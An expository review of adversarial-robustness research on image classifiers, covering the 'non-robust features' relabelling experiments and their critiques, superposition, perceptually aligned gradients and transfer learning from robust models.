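The first three rows use the same training method, so the gain in the third must come from the data. Its score is still far below that of adversarial training. Starting from random noise instead of another photograph raised the score at ε = 0.5 to 29.40%. Part of the remaining gap seems to come from the difference between altered and ordinary images. At ε = 0.25, a model trained on the altered images scored 62.49% on test images altered in the same way and 48.27% on ordinary ones.

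### Training on wrong labels

The better-known experiment tests whether a network can learn anything from non-robust features alone. Ilyas and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a target class, and ran 100 steps of PGD to make a standard model assign the image to that class. They limited the perturbation to an L2 norm of at most 0.5, so the image looked unchanged. They labeled each perturbed image with its target class, trained a new network only on these images, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

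In one version they chose the target at random. In the other they always used the next class in the list, so they labelled every cat "deer" and every dog "frog". They did the same for Restricted ImageNet with a budget of 3. The table gives percentage accuracy on the unmodified test set.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
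| Perturbed, fixed wrong labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The networks learned something useful about what a deer looks like from each relabelled set, although a person studying the same set would not.

The fixed-label version has the lower scores but is the stronger test. With random labels, the visible content of an image is unrelated to its label, so only the perturbation is predictive. With fixed labels, the visible content predicts the training label perfectly but leads to the wrong answer at test time, since every training image labeled "deer" shows a cat. A network that learned from ears and fur would label test cats "deer" and get almost none right. The trained network gave the true label 43.7% of the time and the shifted one 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues built the set with a robust model, whose predictions such small changes rarely alter, the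 figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. The network trained on that set had learned from the visible content, as expected if the attack on the first model had supplied the brittle patterns.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also tests its explanation of attack transfer by training five architectures on the fixed-label set made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from this set.

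### A case with Gaussians

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case simple enough for proofs, in which the two classes have Gaussian distributions with opposite means and the same spread. Suppose one measurement has mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. The two measurements separate the classes equally well, and the best standard classifier gives them weights of 1 and 10. An input at the positive mean then scores 2. Moving the first measurement by 0.2 can lower the score to 1.8, while moving the second by 0.2 can lower it to 0. The vulnerability comes from the mismatch between the spread of the data, which differs between the measurements, and the L2 norm, which treats the two moves as the same size. For a fixed total variance, vulnerability is lowest when the spread is equal in all directions. In a slightly relaxed version of the problem,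 adversarial training learns the true means but overestimates the spread of the second measurement, which reduces its weight.

In another example, a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training produces a non-robust one. The theory therefore doesn't require classes to overlap, which makes it compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that real image classes lie far apart.

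### The 2019 objections and the replies

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on the paper. The same six researchers replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether visible features explained part of the random-label result. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can change it by 0.1. The attack cannot reverse the feature, but it can shift it slightly towards the assigned label. Under random labels, the feature starts out uncorrelated with the label, so even this small shift creates a correlation that a network can use.

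To measure the leak, Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-label data using only ten linear features that he could prove were robust. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. He compared this with 88%, which appears to be the Restricted ImageNet figure; the CIFAR-10 result was 63.3%. Guessing would give 10%, so the leak accounts for about a quarter of the network's accuracy above chance. This is a minimum, because more complex robust features might recover more. On the fixed-label data, the same classifier scored 6.81%, worse than guessing. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-label set with this problem in mind, and Goh agreed that its result was better supported.

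The most damaging comment for a literal reading of the paper's title was Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He attacked one ResNet-18 while keeping ten others correct, by minimising

```
loss(attacked model, target class) + average loss(other models, true class)
```

This pushes the search away from patterns that all the networks share. He then repeated the fixed-label experiment with the resulting images. The table shows his results as percentages for an L∞ budget of 8/255.

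| Attack | Fools the attacked model | Transfers to a new model | Model trained on the images: true label | Model trained on the images: shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |

Nakkiran's attack fools its target almost every time, yet a new network trained on the perturbations learns nothing about the real classes from them. So some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network. In the PGD row, Nakkiran's new network followed the visible content more often than the perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues had reported the opposite, with 43.7% for the perturbation and 16.2% for the visible content. With an L2 budget of 2.5, the two were closer, at 33.2% for the perturbation and 27.3% for the visible content. The finding that networks can learn from non-robust features seems secure, but whether they prefer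 them apparently depends on the attack.

Nakkiran built an artificial dataset in which the visible signal is highly robust. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand L∞ changes of 0.9. When a ResNet-18 was trained until it had memorised 10,000 examples, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 altered its predictions on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass over the data gave a robust network, so overfitting causes the vulnerability in this dataset.

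He also called the definition of a non-robust feature "vacuous", because every distribution has some. Changing a robust feature's values only at points that lie near real images but never occur in the data produces a function that is just as useful but that an attacker can reverse. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, found a related flaw. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a brittle, useless one produces something that counts as useful and non-robust. Engstrom and colleagues accepted Goh's point about the definition but said that the fixed-label experiment excludes such mixtures. An attack would reverse only the useless part of the mixture, the useful part would stay attached to the wrong label, and the new network would fail on the test set. This defends the experiment well, but the theory still lacks a definition that matches what the experiment found.

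Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, proposed that the relabelling result is one case of learning from a model's errors. He trained a network on unmodified images that were all mislabelled and found that it, too, generalised to the original test set. Engstrom and colleagues illustrated how this could work with a fairly accurate model that associates green backgrounds with frogs. It will label a horse on grass "frog", and a second model trained on that label can learn the same association. They regarded this as the same process as in their own experiment, where one network passes its features to another. Wallace's result makes the experiment look less strange, but the two accounts are compatible, because the second network could not do well on real photographs unless the features it inherited were predictive.

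Engstrom and colleagues' general answer was that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and had never claimed that the dataset alone is responsible. Fixing bugs would therefore not be enough. Nakkiran's experiments don't contradict this narrower claim, and he wrote that some adversarial examples are bugs and others come from useful features. His attack even supports their account of transfer, since models trained on the perturbations that failed to transfer also failed to learn useful features from them. Still, the words "are not bugs" in the paper's title made the stronger reading natural.

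### How useful the features are

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether non-robust features should be called "useful". They built training sets from the representations of a robust and a standard model, as Ilyas and colleagues had, and used them for self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. One method matched different crops of the same image, another filled in hidden patches, and a third removed noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with ordinary images.

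On CIFAR-10, the worst ratio across these methods and supervised learning was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. Attacks transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between supervised and self-supervised networks. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

Li and colleagues' results conflict with those of Ilyas and colleagues less than their title suggests. Under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, a useful feature only has to correlate with the label, and a pattern can do that even if learning it doesn't help a network fill in missing patches. Li and colleagues use a stricter definition of usefulness. Their results still limit how much of the vulnerability anyone can attribute to the data, because the training objective evidently affects which brittle patterns a network learns.

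Non-robust features can also mislead a network without an attack. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared standard and robust ResNet-50s on the 50,000 unmodified ImageNet validation images, using checkpoints from Salman's 2020 work with the lab. The robust model, trained at an L2 budget of 1, correctly classified 2,140 images (4.28%) that the standard model got wrong. The standard model was right and the robust model wrong on 5,002.

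Removing fine detail from the 2,140 images raised the standard model's accuracy on them from zero to 31.8%. The same filter lowered its accuracy to 85.1% on images that both models had classified correctly. When Zhang and colleagues added the misleading detail to other images, it produced the same wrong label only 0.17% of the time. Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 images from the group and added 873 new ones.

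The 4.28% probably overestimates the harm from non-robust features, since two standard networks trained from different random starts would also disagree on some images. The images were also selected because the standard model gets them wrong, so any change to them can only help. The filtering result is still expected under the 2019 definition, because a feature that correlates with the label on average will indicate the wrong label on some images.

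### Separating the two kinds of example

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how many adversarial examples exploit predictive patterns and how many are "adversarial bugs", which exploit quirks of one network. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and measured how far a perturbation moved the copies' average prediction. The score is this distance divided by the usual distance between predictions for clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the perturbation moves the copies' prediction about as far as a change of class would, and a score near 0 means that it has little effect beyond the attacked network.

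For a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful PGD examples scored below 0.1 at an L∞ budget of 1/255. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs thus seem to need smaller changes, while PGD mostly finds predictive patterns when the budget is large enough. That would explain why the 2019 relabelling experiments worked with ordinary attacks. Crawford and colleagues repeated those experiments and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed labels.

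The score relies on the assumption that an example which transfers must exploit a pattern in the data. A separate test gave some support for this. After the random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training, ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. For examples made with Nakkiran's method, the network returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

Findings disagree more sharply about the training set built from a robust model. Crawford and colleagues found that a network trained on it in the ordinary way had 42.2% robust accuracy at L∞ 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training at the larger budget. This shows that the dataset gives little protection against a standard attack. It doesn't refute the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported at an L2 budget of 0.5, because an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change more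 than three times as large. Li and colleagues had also measured low robust accuracy, 12.37% under AutoAttack at 4/255, and inferred that robust features alone cannot make a network robust.

Crawford and colleagues reject that inference. If the network had learned only robust features and remained vulnerable to bugs, most successful attacks on it should have had low scores, but at 8/255 only 9.6% scored below 0.1. When they used this network's representations to build another dataset, its images looked like those from a standard model. Their explanation is that robust features are made up of many brittle features, so a network trained in the ordinary way on "robust" images can learn the brittle parts separately. If so, Ilyas and colleagues were wrong to think they had effectively removed non-robust features from the dataset, although their finding that changing the data alone improves robustness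 still holds.

### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, looked for the cause in how networks store features. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. This works well while few features are active at once. But if a target feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each, an attacker who activates each of those by only 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the target's activation.

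They first tested the idea in small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it, except for a dip when features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability.

For evidence from real networks, Gorton and Lewis used the lab's ResNet-18 models, trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets from 0 to 5. No one can measure superposition directly in such a network, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust models, as expected if those models contain less superposition. PGD also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351.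 The first result is indirect evidence, though, because robust models discard fine detail, which may also make their activations easier to rebuild.

Superposition can account for the relabelling experiments if the overlapping features are useful ones, because a perturbation that activates them would carry real information about the target class. To that extent it is compatible with the explanation from Ilyas and colleagues, since the data could contain many predictive patterns that the network represents with too much overlap. But the two explanations disagree about the main cause of vulnerability. If the main cause is brittle patterns in the data, a much wider network should remain vulnerable after standard training, because using those patterns still lowers its loss. If the main cause is superposition, a wider network should be less vulnerable, provided it doesn't use the extra width to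 represent more features. Gorton and Lewis could vary superposition in their small networks but not in a ResNet, so they could not tell how much of a real model's vulnerability it causes.

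## What robust training changes in representations and gradients

If adversarial training stops a network from relying on brittle patterns, its representation should depend mostly on things people can see. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* by searching for images that produce a given representation. The library's developers list the same paper as *Learning Perceptually-Aligned Representations via Adversarial Robustness*.

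### Recovering an image from its representation

The search starts from a source image x₁ and changes it until its representation R matches that of a target image x₂:

```
minimise over δ:   ‖ R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂) ‖₂
```

Suppose the source shows a dog and the target a bird. With a standard ResNet-50, the search ends at an image that still looks like the dog but has almost the same representation as the bird. With a ResNet-50 trained adversarially in L2, it ends at an image that has the bird's main visible features, though it isn't an exact copy.

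A toy case suggests why. Suppose the representation is a single number, w₁a + w₂b, where a measures something visible and b measures a faint pattern, and gradient descent has to raise that number by 10. It changes a and b in proportion to their weights. If w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 100, a changes by about 0.001 and b by 0.1, too little for anyone to notice. If training has reduced w₂ to 0.1, a changes by about 9.9 and b by 1.0, so most of the change is visible.

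Engstrom and colleagues also limited how far the search could move from the source in L2. With the standard model, the search could get close to the target's representation while barely changing the image, but with the robust model it needed a limit far larger than the ε used in training. Adversarial training therefore changed the representation well outside the small region it directly covers around each training image.

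The search also worked when it started from random noise and when the target came from a class missing from the training data. Mixing two representations and inverting the result gave plausible intermediate images without the ghosting that comes from mixing pixels.

### Single features and the meaning of "prior"

Feature visualisation applies the same kind of search to one coordinate of the representation:

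```
maximise over δ:   R(x₀ + δ)ᵢ
```

Changing an image to maximise one coordinate of a standard network's representation tends to produce an image that looks meaningless or much like the starting point. Earlier researchers made such images readable by adding penalties, random shifts or smoothing, but these additions make it hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the network. Engstrom and colleagues needed none of them with a robust model. Each coordinate tended to produce the same recognisable pattern from different starting images, and the same pattern appeared in the test photographs that activated the coordinate most strongly. They could also add a feature such as stripes to a photograph by increasing the corresponding coordinate until it exceeded all the others.

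"Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations" calls robustness a "prior" because robust training builds in an assumption about which features are useful. Convolutional layers similarly make a network respond to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears. Robust training assumes that a model should ignore changes people ignore, and the set of permitted perturbations, Δ, defines those changes.

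The argument rules out some features that people don't use, but others may remain. A small L2 ball also covers few of the changes that people ignore, excluding heavy fog, for example.

### Generating images with a classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this property to generate pictures. They computed the mean and covariance of the training images in a class and drew a random seed x₀ from a Gaussian distribution with those values. The seed has roughly the colours and layout of the class but no clear object. They then ran PGD towards the class y:

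```
minimise over x′ :  L(x′, y)    subject to  ‖x′ − x₀‖₂ ≤ ε
```

On a robust model, a targeted attack with a large budget adds visible parts of the target class to the seed image. The ImageNet classifier used for this was only 45% accurate.

On ImageNet, images generated with a robust classifier had a better Inception Score than images from BigGAN, then a leading image generator, but a worse Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). BigGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The Inception Score is high when a separate pretrained classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across images. The robust classifier scored 259.0, BigGAN 233.1, and real training images 331.9. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images inside a network, and lower is better. The robust classifier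 scored 36.0 and BigGAN 7.4.

Santurkar and colleagues attributed the disagreement between the Inception Score and FID to attack transfer. The robust classifier's samples are essentially adversarial examples, so they are likely to draw confident predictions from the scoring classifier too. A GAN is trained directly to produce images that are hard to distinguish from real ones, which should lower its FID. If this is right, the Inception Score overstates how realistic the robust classifier's images are. The image sizes also differed (224 pixels across against BigGAN's 256), and BigGAN's Inception Score fell to 166.5 at 128 pixels. On CIFAR-10, the robust classifier did worse on the Inception Score as well, scoring 7.5 against BigGAN's 9.22.

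The same method can fill in missing regions of a photograph by raising the score of the true class while penalising changes elsewhere. For super-resolution, PGD starts from a crudely enlarged image and stays close to it. On Restricted ImageNet, this gave a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 21.53, compared with 21.30 for bicubic interpolation, a standard way of enlarging images. The squared error was only about 5% lower, although the images looked sharper around the main object.

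The method failed to produce a meaningful translation from horses to zebras when it used an L∞-robust classifier trained on only those two classes, apparently because the classifier had learned to use the background. A robust model's gradients can show which features it relies on, but those features may be the wrong ones.

### Are aligned gradients specific to adversarial training?

These results depend on perceptually aligned gradients. Gradients with respect to the image are perceptually aligned when following them changes the image in ways people recognise as belonging to the target class. The usual test is to run a targeted attack with a large ε and look at the resulting image.

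Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tried a different route to robustness, randomised smoothing. A smoothed classifier averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the image:

```
smoothed f(x) = E[ f(x + noise) ],   noise drawn from N(0, σ²I)
```

Moving x slightly hardly changes the collection of noisy copies, so it hardly changes the average. This gives a provable guarantee within an L2 ball.

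Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5, estimated each gradient from 20 noisy copies, and ran attacks with an L2 budget of 40. Spread evenly, this budget changes each pixel value by about 26 out of 255. The attacks produced recognisable features of the target class, while the same attacks on a standard network produced something closer to noise. More smoothing tended to give one coherent object instead of scattered parts. Their generated images often lacked overall coherence; in one example, a solar dish was made of several overlapping dishes.

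Adversarial training isn't necessary for aligned gradients. But the main experiments used a base network trained on noisy images, so they don't separate the effect of averaging from the effect of training with noise.

### Does alignment make a model robust?

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the question. They trained classifiers to have aligned gradients without showing them any perturbed images. Their loss adds a second term to cross-entropy:

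```
cross-entropy + λ · sum over classes t of [ 1 − cos( gradient of score t, g(x, t) ) ]
```

Here g(x, t) is the direction in which the image should change to look more like class t. No one can observe that direction, so Ganz and colleagues used substitutes. The simplest pointed from the image towards an example of the class, the class mean, or the nearest image in the class. Others came from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise.

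The resulting models were substantially more robust than standard ones and about as robust as adversarially trained ones. The method did better than adversarial training when data were scarce and when Ganz and colleagues trained vision transformers from scratch. Adding the alignment term to existing adversarial training methods raised robustness by up to 2.24% against familiar attacks and 5.25% against unfamiliar ones.

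For a very small L2 attack, the largest possible change in a class score is ε times the length of its gradient, whatever the gradient's direction. The alignment term controls only direction, so it isn't guaranteed to improve robustness. A plausible reason it does is that it makes the network separate classes along the long path from one real image to another, which leaves less need for steep changes in the score. But the experiment tests alignment only with the chosen directions, and a line from a photograph to a class mean is only a rough stand-in for human perception.

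### Off-manifold robustness

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation that covers both adversarial training and smoothing. Realistic images are a small subset of all possible pixel settings, and this subset is often called the data manifold. A model is robust off the manifold if its output changes less when an image moves away from this set than when it moves along it.

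In the toy case above, let a be a movement along the manifold and b a movement off it. A model with weights of 1 on a and 0.1 on b has the gradient (1, 0.1), which lies within six degrees of the manifold, so following it changes the image mostly realistically. With weights of 1 and 100, the gradient points almost straight off the manifold.

Put this way, the link between off-manifold robustness and aligned gradients is close to a restatement. The claim that several forms of robust training produce this imbalance is more informative. Srinivas and colleagues also identified three regimes of robustness, with alignment highest at an intermediate level, so more robustness doesn't always mean better-aligned gradients. This makes sense, since a model that becomes too insensitive will also stop responding to meaningful changes.

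### Pictures and measurements

Most of this evidence consists of images that researchers judged by eye. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather and colleagues (2023) asked people to identify such images. A model metamer is an image or sound made to match the activations of a natural one at a chosen stage of a network. Making one is a form of representation inversion. People typically could not recognise metamers from the late stages of standard networks. This was true of both vision and hearing networks, and of networks trained with or without labels.

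Other networks had trouble recognizing the same metamers. How well they recognized a model's metamers on average correlated strongly with how well people did. Much of the mismatch between people and a given network therefore comes from quirks of that network, like those that Nakkiran's attack exploited.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked at all the images that a classifier assigns to a class with high confidence. For CIFAR-10 they started from random noise, followed the gradient until the class probability passed 90%, and repeated this to collect a sample. They then estimated how many dimensions the sample fills, using the variances λ along its principal directions:

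```
participation ratio = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)
```

Three directions with variances 4, 4 and 0 give 64/32, or 2. Equal variance in every direction gives the full number of dimensions.

The participation ratio measures roughly how many dimensions a set of images varies along. It is about 10 for natural CIFAR-10 images of one class. For images that a standard network confidently calls a cat, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, so almost any direction in pixel space leads to such images. Across 18 networks, including MadryLab's, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust network. CLIP, which was trained on image-caption pairs, had ratios of about 2,650 for "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a truck" at the same image size, so the ratio was still high despite training on captions.

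Salvatore and colleagues also compared the principal directions that explain 90% of the variance in natural images with the same number from each network's sample. They measured similarity as the average cosine of the angles between the two subspaces. Standard networks scored about the same as random subspaces, and the most robust networks scored only slightly higher. Most of the sampled images looked like noise, even those from a network with 43% robust accuracy. Recognisable horses, dogs and deer appeared only for the most robust networks, in the classes with the lowest dimensions.

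The 2019 pictures came from different kinds of search, which may be why they seem to conflict with this result. Engstrom and colleagues matched a whole representation, which constrains an image much more than a single class probability does. Santurkar and colleagues started from seeds that already had the colours and layout of the class, which probably accounts for some of the realism. The 90% threshold also makes the 2026 samples more extreme than the images these networks normally handle, because robust networks give correctly classified test photographs a probability of only 60% to 70%. Robust gradients can be meaningful near real photographs even if most of the images that a network confidently puts in a class are meaningless. The measurements do rule out the stronger idea that a robust model's classes contain roughly the images that people would put in them.

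### Using robust features to measure similarity

A recent application needs only the weaker property. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) aimed to explain a classifier's decision by showing a similar image that it would classify differently. Searching for the smallest change that alters the classification tends to produce an adversarial example, which doesn't explain the decision.

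They therefore measured changes between images using the activations of a separate robust model. By default, this was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with an L2 budget of 3.0, which they credit to MadryLab's library. They built a path of generated images from the original to an example of the desired class and adjusted it to keep the changes in those activations small. They then let the last image on the path change, moving it towards the original while preserving the new label. When they used a standard ResNet-50's activations to build paths between images, the images along them faded and jumped between classes.

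On photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, a method that optimises robust features changed the label 95% of the time. Measured with a separate robust network, its images were an average distance of 0.31 from the originals, compared with 1.75 for the best alternative. That measure favours methods that optimise robust features. Measured with a standard VGG-16 network, the gap was much smaller, at 0.53 against 0.65.

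In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) adversarially train a classifier to detect where an image generator has drifted from its intended path, then follow the classifier's gradient to correct the sample. Visible features also reduce privacy. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) found that attackers can generally reconstruct more training data from more robust models.

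### Transfer learning

If robust representations are more general, they should be useful for new tasks. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Salman, Ilyas and colleagues tested this on 12 image-classification datasets. They trained standard and L2-robust versions of four ResNet-based networks on ImageNet and adapted them in two ways. Fixed-feature transfer freezes the network's weights and trains only a new linear layer on its representation. Full-network transfer starts from these weights and updates all of them.

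The table gives the best accuracy in per cent for each type of model.

| Dataset | Fixed, standard | Fixed, robust | Full, standard | Full, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 38.69 | 44.14 | 86.57 | 86.24 |
| Birdsnap | 48.35 | 50.72 | 75.71 | 76.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.31 | 95.53 | 97.63 | 98.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.14 | 81.08 | 85.99 | 89.04 |
| Caltech-101 | 90.12 | 92.76 | 94.75 | 95.62 |
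| Caltech-256 | 82.78 | 85.08 | 86.55 | 87.62 |
| Cars | 44.63 | 50.67 | 91.52 | 91.48 |
| Textures (DTD) | 70.09 | 70.37 | 75.80 | 76.93 |
| Flowers | 91.90 | 91.84 | 97.04 | 97.21 |
| Food | 65.79 | 69.26 | 88.64 | 89.12 |
| Pets | 91.83 | 92.05 | 94.20 | 94.53 |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 55.92 | 58.75 | 63.72 | 64.89 |

Robust models have a very large advantage on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when the features are fixed. Updating the whole network shrinks the advantage to 3 points on CIFAR-100 and at most 1.2 elsewhere, and standard models are slightly ahead on Aircraft and Cars. The smallest differences deserve little weight because each robust score is the best over several values of ε as well as over architectures, which gives robust models more chances to score well.

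The results for the widest network, WideResNet-50-4, are another reason for caution. Its fixed-feature accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 79.81% with standard training to 89.90% at ε = 0.01, although a perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by less than a hundredth of a brightness level. The other three networks changed by no more than 2.6 points at the same ε, so something besides ordinary robustness may explain part of WideResNet-50-4's gain. Many of the best robust scores came from this network. With ResNet-50 instead, the CIFAR-10 gain is still 15 points, but the Caltech-256 gain falls from 2.3 points to 0.3.

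The best ε was between 1 and 3 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and roughly ten times smaller for most of the other datasets. On the texture dataset, a ResNet-50's fixed-feature accuracy fell from 68.14% with standard training to 59.59% at ε = 3. Salman and colleagues suggested that tasks with fine distinctions need a small ε, because a model trained to ignore changes smaller than ε can't separate classes that differ only by such a change. To test this, they shrank every dataset's images to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged them again, which removes fine detail. ε then affected accuracy on the other datasets in almost the same way as on CIFAR.

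Robust models transfer well even though they are less accurate on ImageNet, and higher ImageNet accuracy usually predicts better transfer. To separate the two effects, Salman and colleagues fixed ε at 3 and varied the architecture. Among these robust models, ImageNet accuracy predicted full-network transfer accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.79 among standard models. The same architecture did better on CIFAR-10 when trained robustly, despite its lower ImageNet accuracy. One architecture reached 98.67% on CIFAR-10 and 66.12% on ImageNet with robust training, compared with 97.84% and 77.37% with standard training. ImageNet accuracy and robustness therefore each seem to improve transfer, at least to CIFAR-10.

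Robust starting weights also improved object detection slightly, raising average precision from 52.80 to 53.87 on the PASCAL VOC dataset and from 39.80 to 40.07 on the larger COCO. These experiments all began with convolutional networks trained on ImageNet labels, so they don't show whether the advantage carries over to vision transformers or to models pretrained on captions.
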